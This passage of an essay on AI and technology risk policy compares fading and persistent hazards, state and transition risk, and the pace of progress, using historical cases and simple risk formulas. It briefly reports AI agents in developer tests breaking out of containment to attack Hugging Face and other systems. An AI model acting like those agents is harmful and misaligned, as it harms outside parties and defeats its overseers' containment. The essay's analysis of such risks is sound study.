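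The most serious objection concerns failures that leave no chance to learn from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers normally make things safe by trial and error, but that an AI system more capable than humanity would allow only one trial. Fixes that worked on weaker systems might fail when first needed on a system strong enough to take control. If they are right, it doesn't matter whether the hazard would fade with experience, because no one would survive the first failure.

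Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND reported an intermediate view in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018). Participants in their workshops thought danger would peak just after AI made a new military capability possible, such as tracking an enemy's missile launchers. At that point the system would be useful enough to deploy but still unreliable, and rival states would not yet have adjusted to it. They expected the danger to decline later and thought AI might eventually make fewer errors than people. They also expected peacetime development to help, because work could continue past the point of first use until the system was reliable or its limits were well understood.

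That describes an early-stage hazard, but a series of them can add up to a lasting one. Suppose each new capability adds a risk r when people adopt it, this risk halves every h years, and a new capability arrives every s years. Just after each arrival, the total risk settles at

r / (1 − 2^(−s/h))

If each new capability starts with risk r, which halves every two years, the total risk settles at 2r when a capability arrives every two years and at 6.3r when one arrives every six months, even though each hazard fades at the same rate. The formula assumes that every capability is equally risky and that lessons from one do not help with the next. It therefore overstates the total if learning carries over and understates it if later capabilities are more dangerous.

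### Where the two sides part

People disagree about whether a technology must be widely used before it causes harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on slow adoption by customers, and robotaxis support it. The attack on Hugging Face counts against it, because the agents were in a developer's own test and no customer had adopted them. A system that can reach other people's computers can harm outsiders before adoption begins. Defenders of the argument could fairly answer that the damage was limited and that isolating a test is a familiar engineering problem.

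They also differ on how quickly people would notice a failure. Hugging Face was attacked from 11 to 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins more than three months after the earliest test involved. These delays are short compared with the decades it took to notice the harm from asbestos, but long for software that acts within seconds. Hugging Face's own monitoring worked in July, which supports the essay's emphasis on resilience.

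Another premise is that fixes accumulate from one model to the next. Waymo's advantage held steady as its mileage grew 38-fold, which is evidence that a good record can survive expansion and repeated software changes in one narrow task. The Astra simulation is evidence that a more capable general model can be worse than its predecessor in an important way. Anthropic's ten mitigated failures suggest that repairs could become much faster. The dispute is over whether failures are fixed faster than new ones appear, and none of this evidence compares the two rates. A developer could do so by recording, for each new model, how many serious failures were new, how many were old ones returning, and how long each took to fix.

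The remaining premise concerns whether the first very serious failure would be recoverable. The 2026 incidents aren't enough to settle this. People contained all of them and wrote reports afterwards, but both sides would expect small failures to be recoverable. The incidents are more useful as precursors. To estimate how close they came to something worse, an investigator would have to know which remaining safeguards could have prevented the agents from doing greater damage, and how likely those safeguards were to work against a more capable model.

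## Deciding how to act before the answer is known

People usually have to decide what to do about a hazard years before anyone can tell whether it will fade. They can err by waiting for a persistent hazard to fade or by restricting a technology whose hazard is only temporary. A worldwide ban on making nitroglycerin in 1866, for example, would have prevented further explosions like those of that April, but it would also have prevented the development of dynamite.

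### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that a hazard is persistent. Let W be the cost of waiting for it to fade if it is in fact persistent, and R the cost of restricting the technology if the hazard would have faded anyway. Restriction has the lower expected cost if p × W is greater than (1 − p) × R, which is the same as

p > R / (W + R)

Suppose that waiting would do £1 billion of harm over 20 years if the hazard is persistent, and that restriction would lose £200 million of benefits over the same period if it is temporary. Restriction is then the better choice if the probability that the hazard is persistent is above 17 per cent. At 10 per cent, waiting has an expected cost of £100 million and restriction £180 million, so waiting is better even though it risks a loss five times as large.

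The next table shows how the threshold changes when people can correct one mistake more easily than the other.

| Assumption | W (£ million) | R (£ million) | Restrict if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either mistake lasts 20 years | 1,000 | 200 | 17% |
| People correct either mistake after 5 years | 250 | 50 | 17% |
| Only a mistaken restriction ends after 5 years | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Waiting does permanent damage | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
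| Restriction ends the technology for good | 1,000 | 2,000 | 67% |

Correcting both mistakes sooner makes each less harmful but does not favour either restricting the technology or allowing it. The probability of a persistent hazard needed to justify a restriction changes when one mistake is harder to undo than the other. If the harm is permanent and a restriction is easy to lift, even a small chance of a persistent hazard justifies restricting the technology. But restrictions can be irreversible too, for example if the engineers leave the field and the only manufacturer closes.

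Nobody can estimate p precisely for a new hazard, but the calculation shows how precise the estimate has to be. In the fourth case, the better choice is the same whether p is 10 per cent or 60 per cent. The calculation also shows how much research is worth. With p at 10 per cent in the first case, a study that settled the question at once would be worth up to £100 million, because that is the expected cost of the better choice without it. The long-term research on leaded petrol that a government committee urged in 1926 would have cost very little compared with the possible harm.

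### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

In 1900 American legislatures could have limited the speed of new cars with almost no disruption, but so few people were dying in car crashes that they had little reason to. By 1937 legislatures had a strong reason, but many Americans had chosen homes and jobs that they could reach only by car.

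Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that they could correct easily, to look for mistakes early and to keep alternatives available, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. Following this advice keeps both W and R in the table small.

Some technologies are easier to change than others. A better pump could spread quickly through the young steamboat fleet, but asbestos stays in a building for as long as the building stands. A company can withdraw an AI model within a day if the model runs on the company's own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

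The dilemma also overstates how little people know at the start. Asbestos and leaded petrol both prompted early warnings, but historians remember these warnings because they were right. Officials at the time had to distinguish them from warnings that proved wrong, and manufacturers often had the most information.

### Trial and error, and where it fails

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people discover how to make things safe mainly by using them. He recommended trying new technologies in small steps, watching for harm and correcting mistakes. If regulators demand proof of safety first, he argued, nobody can gain the experience that would supply the proof, and people remain exposed to older dangers that the new technology could have reduced. He thought that general resources such as wealth, knowledge and medical skill protect a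 society from surprises better than plans for particular disasters that may never happen. He made an exception for dangers that experts can predict reliably. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends this kind of resilience for similar reasons.

Boilers and jet aircraft mostly support Wildavsky's argument, since their makers learned a great deal from accidents. Delayed harms weaken it, because a trial of asbestos could look successful for 20 years after people were exposed.

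The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a more basic objection in a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or an equally permanent loss. Trial and error cannot work for these risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. People developed their habits and institutions by dealing with dangers that most of a community survived, so past success does little to prepare them for a danger that nobody would survive. Bostrom concluded that people have to foresee such dangers and act before the first one occurs.

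Foresight is hard to check, though. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that a convincing warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster, so they might never learn whether the warning was right. He thinks the dispute over catastrophic risk from advanced AI may be hard to settle without a catastrophe. A defender of Wildavsky could add that people can imagine any number of catastrophes, and that trying to prevent them all would also stop useful work, including work on vaccines that could prevent a catastrophe.

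Much of this disagreement depends on whether smaller failures with the same cause would come first. People can learn from such failures even when the worst possible accident is enormous, but not if the first failure could also be the largest.

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse proposed a middle course in *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), a study of how Americans dealt with toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, ozone depletion and the greenhouse effect. They recommended that people keep learning by trial and error, but limit the damage an early mistake could do, lean towards caution at first, test the most serious uncertainties deliberately, and relax or tighten the limits as evidence came in.

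Genetic engineering followed this course most closely. In 1974 a group of American biologists called for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Two years later the National Institutes of Health banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and required others to use contained laboratories, or bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In one test of the danger, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria and found that the risk of infection was very small. The agency then relaxed its rules in stages.

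Regulators can use the rule of three to judge how fast to expand such trials. After 1,000 uses without an accident, they can be 95 per cent confident that another 1,000 would cause no more than about three accidents on average. If those also cause no accidents, regulators can allow 2,000 more with the same upper estimate of about three, then 4,000 more. Total use doubles at each review, so it could grow from 1,000 to a million in ten steps. This schedule is too fast for harms that take years to appear, and unsuitable when even one accident would be intolerable.

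A bounded trial also needs containment that works, and the containment around the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face failed. If the system being tested may try to get out, its containment needs to be tested separately first.

### State risk and transition risk

Regulators can also affect how quickly a technology advances. Whether a slower pace is safer depends partly on whether the danger comes from staying in the current state or from moving to a new one.

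A state risk accumulates as long as a society remains in a certain condition. A transition risk, also called a step risk, comes from moving to another condition and ends when the move is complete. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). An asteroid strike is a state risk, because it is more likely over 20 years than over 10. Bostrom's example of a transition risk is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

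Transition and state risks differ from early-stage and persistent hazards. An early-stage hazard shrinks because people improve the technology, while a transition risk ends because the change is over, whether or not anyone has learned anything. One technology can also involve both transition and state risks. Rival countries face a transition risk while one of them is introducing a new nuclear weapon, and a state risk for as long as they keep their arsenals.

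### How speed changes the chance of survival

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a simple formula for the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether:

chance of survival = exp(−X)

X is the hazard rate, or the chance of catastrophe per year, summed over time. Suppose a society takes 50 years to pass through a dangerous range of technology and faces a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year. X is then 50 × 0.002, or 0.10, and the chance of survival is 90.5 per cent. The table shows what happens if the same passage takes 25 years.

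| Yearly hazard depends on | Hazard at double speed | X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology level only | 0.2% | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| Speed | 0.4% | 0.10 | 90.5% |
| Speed squared | 0.8% | 0.20 | 81.9% |

If the danger per year depends only on the technology level, a society that advances twice as fast halves its total danger. If each new experiment carries a fixed danger, speed doesn't change the total. If experiments are more dangerous when many take place at once, perhaps because they share the same safety staff, hurrying increases the total danger.

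These results agree with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's own model. They let the hazard vary with speed raised to a power ζ. The time spent at each technology level varies with 1/speed, so X varies with

speed^(ζ − 1)

If safety policy does not change in response, doubling the speed therefore halves X when ζ is 0, leaves it unchanged when ζ is 1, and doubles it when ζ is 2.

Real societies face state and transition risks together. Suppose that at the present speed state risk contributes 0.08 to X and transition risk contributes 0.02, and that the transition part has a ζ of 2. If v is the new speed as a multiple of the present one, then

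X = 0.08/v + 0.02 × v

Doubling the present speed minimizes X, lowering it from 0.10 to 0.08. If the two contributions are swapped, X is lowest at half the present speed. So two people who agree that the total risk is 0.10 can reasonably disagree about whether to speed up or slow down.

In both versions, X grows without limit as v approaches zero, because the society never leaves its dangerous condition. According to a revised version of the paper, as quoted in *Strategy* (2026) by the business newsletter 2PM, the general result is that the safest rate of growth may have an upper limit but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that the safest rate "may easily be high". Halving the speed is safer in the second version of the example, and regulation can reduce the hazard at any speed, so 2PM goes too far in concluding that speed is the only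 way to reduce exposure.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider how policy might respond to growth. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they become willing to pay more for safety. The hazard can therefore rise at first and then fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve economists use for pollution.

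This response can reverse the result for speed squared. With the values they use elsewhere for people's preferences and the effectiveness of safety measures, doubling the speed for a short time would cut the risk at each technology level by about a third. The reversal applies only once people have begun restricting dangerous technologies, and only if the danger of new technologies does not outgrow what safety spending can offset. It also assumes that one safety measure protects against many experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does but protective equipment in a single laboratory does not.

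In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative simulation, the hazard is now 0.1 per cent a year and starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of survival is about 65 per cent. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. Cutting the hazard by a tenth throughout raises it by about 2.9 points, roughly four times as much. So even in a model that favours faster growth, a modest improvement in safety can do more good than a decade of extra progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies.

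### Whether the danger will ever become small enough

Humanity can survive in the long term only if the yearly hazard falls towards zero quickly enough that its total over all time stays finite. A hazard that levels off above zero can be acceptable for airliners, but not for a catastrophe that would end humanity. At a constant 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe reaches one half after about 350 years and keeps rising towards one. If the hazard never falls below such a level, changing the speed of progress can't prevent a catastrophe, though it may change when it happens.

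The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so low. In *High risk, low reward*, he examines what he calls the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives. He starts with a simpler case in which the risk is the same every century. If r is that risk, the expected number of further centuries is

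(1 − r) / r

If the risk per century stays constant, humanity's expected future is 4 centuries at a risk of 20 per cent and 999 at 0.1 per cent. If humanity instead faces two centuries at 20 per cent and the risk then drops to 1 per cent, Thorstad's formula for the time of perils gives an expected future of about 65 centuries. A drop to 0.01 per cent gives about 6,400. Anyone who expects a very long future therefore has to believe in an extremely large fall in risk, not just a substantial one.

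Thorstad argues that the evidence for such a fall is weak. Settling other planets, for example, would protect people better from an asteroid than from a dangerous technology the settlers took with them. He also criticised an earlier draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, which predicted that growing wealth would eventually make people safe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their present model withstands his criticism. In this model, the hazard can fall to almost nothing even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last, because people keep spending more on safety. But this result holds only if extra consumption quickly loses its value as people get richer, and if policymakers respond well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite researchers who argue that actual policy is far from this ideal. So they explain how the risk could fall that far, but don't give strong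 evidence that it will.

Another reply is that a good chance of reaching safety is enough to justify planning for it. If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe will come at any rate of growth, so someone who cares only about whether it ever happens can plan for the case in which the hazard does fall. People who care mainly about the next century or two also have to consider when it would happen. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can bring the catastrophe forward if the hazard never falls close to zero.

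### Slowing down to learn

Technology can also advance faster than people learn to control it. The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a paper dated November 2026, studies this possibility. He models the period between an AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that outperforms human scientists in every field. His hazard rate combines both kinds of risk:

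hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state risk at the current level of capability, k is the transition risk for each unit of progress, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. One year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level by 64 per cent. Slowing down adds months of exposure but gives researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous systems arrive.

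| Who sets the pace | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three competing companies | 18 months | 75% |
| A common limit that delays the end by at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| The companies' best common limit, with no deadline | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, where it is a judgement. When he starts from 25 per cent instead, the best common limit lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent. In his model, a company acting alone lowers the risk much less. If one of the three slows to the best common pace, the others slow only partly and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent.

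The benefit of slowing down comes from the assumption that safety knowledge grows with time. Without it, Gan finds that delay only adds exposure and that not even a common rule would slow development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example that also depends on this. In it, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances, with the hazard at time t equal to

(1 + t)^g / (1 + t)²

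where g measures how fast technology advances. If g is 0.5, X is 2 and the chance of survival is 13.5 per cent. If g is 1.5, X has no limit and catastrophe is certain.

How fast to proceed therefore depends heavily on whether safety improves with time or with the technology itself. Delayed injuries take the same number of years to appear however good the technology is, and new laws take time too. But better AI might speed up other safety work, as Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers suggests.

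Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the period does, perhaps because a very capable AI that is still under control could help make its successors safe. The results depend on treating the whole danger as temporary. If capability instead stayed at its final level, the state risk continued, and safety research went on at the same pace, Gan's formula would imply an eventual chance of catastrophe above 99 per cent for the competing companies and about 14 per cent for the best common limit. Slowing down would look even better in relative terms, but the risk under the limit would no longer be as low as 6 per cent.

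Gan's calculation leaves out unrelated dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as pandemics. Under the best common limit, people would be exposed to these dangers for another 51 months. If the risk from them is 0.2 per cent a year, the extra exposure adds less than 0.01 to X. In the 75 per cent scenario, their combined risk would have to be about 31 per cent a year to cancel the benefit of the delay.

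### A provisional verdict with a review date

Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the only safeguard against dangerous technology was probably "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". For a particular hazard, each decision can be a short written record. It should include a provisional verdict on the kind of hazard, the observation that would overturn that verdict, limits on exposure until someone has looked for that observation, and a review date.

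Leaded petrol in 1926 is a good case to try this on, because the government committee treated its decision against a ban as provisional but did not make sales depend on further research. The federal limit of 3 cubic centimetres of the additive per gallon matched the most that refiners were already using, so it restricted nobody. A better record could have used only what people knew at the time:

| Part of the record | Leaded petrol in 1926 |
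|---|---|
| Provisional verdict | Poisoning in factories is probably an early-stage hazard. Lead in streets may build up, so treat that hazard as persistent for now. |
| Observation that would overturn it | After five years, lead in dust and in residents is no higher in towns that use the petrol than in similar towns that do not. |
| Exposure limit | Sell the petrol only in a few towns. |
| Review date | 1931. Permission to sell ends then if nobody has done the study. |

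The verdict separates two hazards with different causes. Factory owners could protect workers with closed equipment and ventilation, but drivers could not stop lead from leaving the exhaust. The committee could have justified limiting sales without thinking that lead was likely to build up. If wrongly limiting sales for five years would do a twentieth as much harm as wrongly allowing them everywhere, a 5 per cent chance of a persistent hazard would be enough. Engineers also knew that alcohol reduced engine knock, so drivers would have had an alternative.

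The study has to be large enough to find the effect if it exists. Suppose the standard deviation of lead levels in residents' bodies is 40 per cent of the average. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10 per cent rise, researchers would need about 200 people in a town with leaded petrol and another 200 in a town without it. With only 20 in each, they would probably find no significant difference even if lead had risen that much. Someone other than the manufacturer should choose the towns and publish the measurements.

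Five years would probably have been too short to detect subtle injuries, but long enough to test Midgley's claim about lead in the streets. If lead levels had risen, the restriction would have continued while doctors studied the effects on people. If they had not, officials could have allowed sales in more towns and set a new date, because lead might still be building up slowly in the soil.

If permission had ended automatically, the manufacturer would also have had a reason to support research, because it would have needed an independent study of the public's exposure to keep selling after 1931. Under the actual decision, sales continued whether or not anyone did the study, so the manufacturer had nothing to gain from one and might have lost its market. A restriction needs an end date too, because officials who can leave it in place indefinitely have little reason to find out whether it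 is still necessary.
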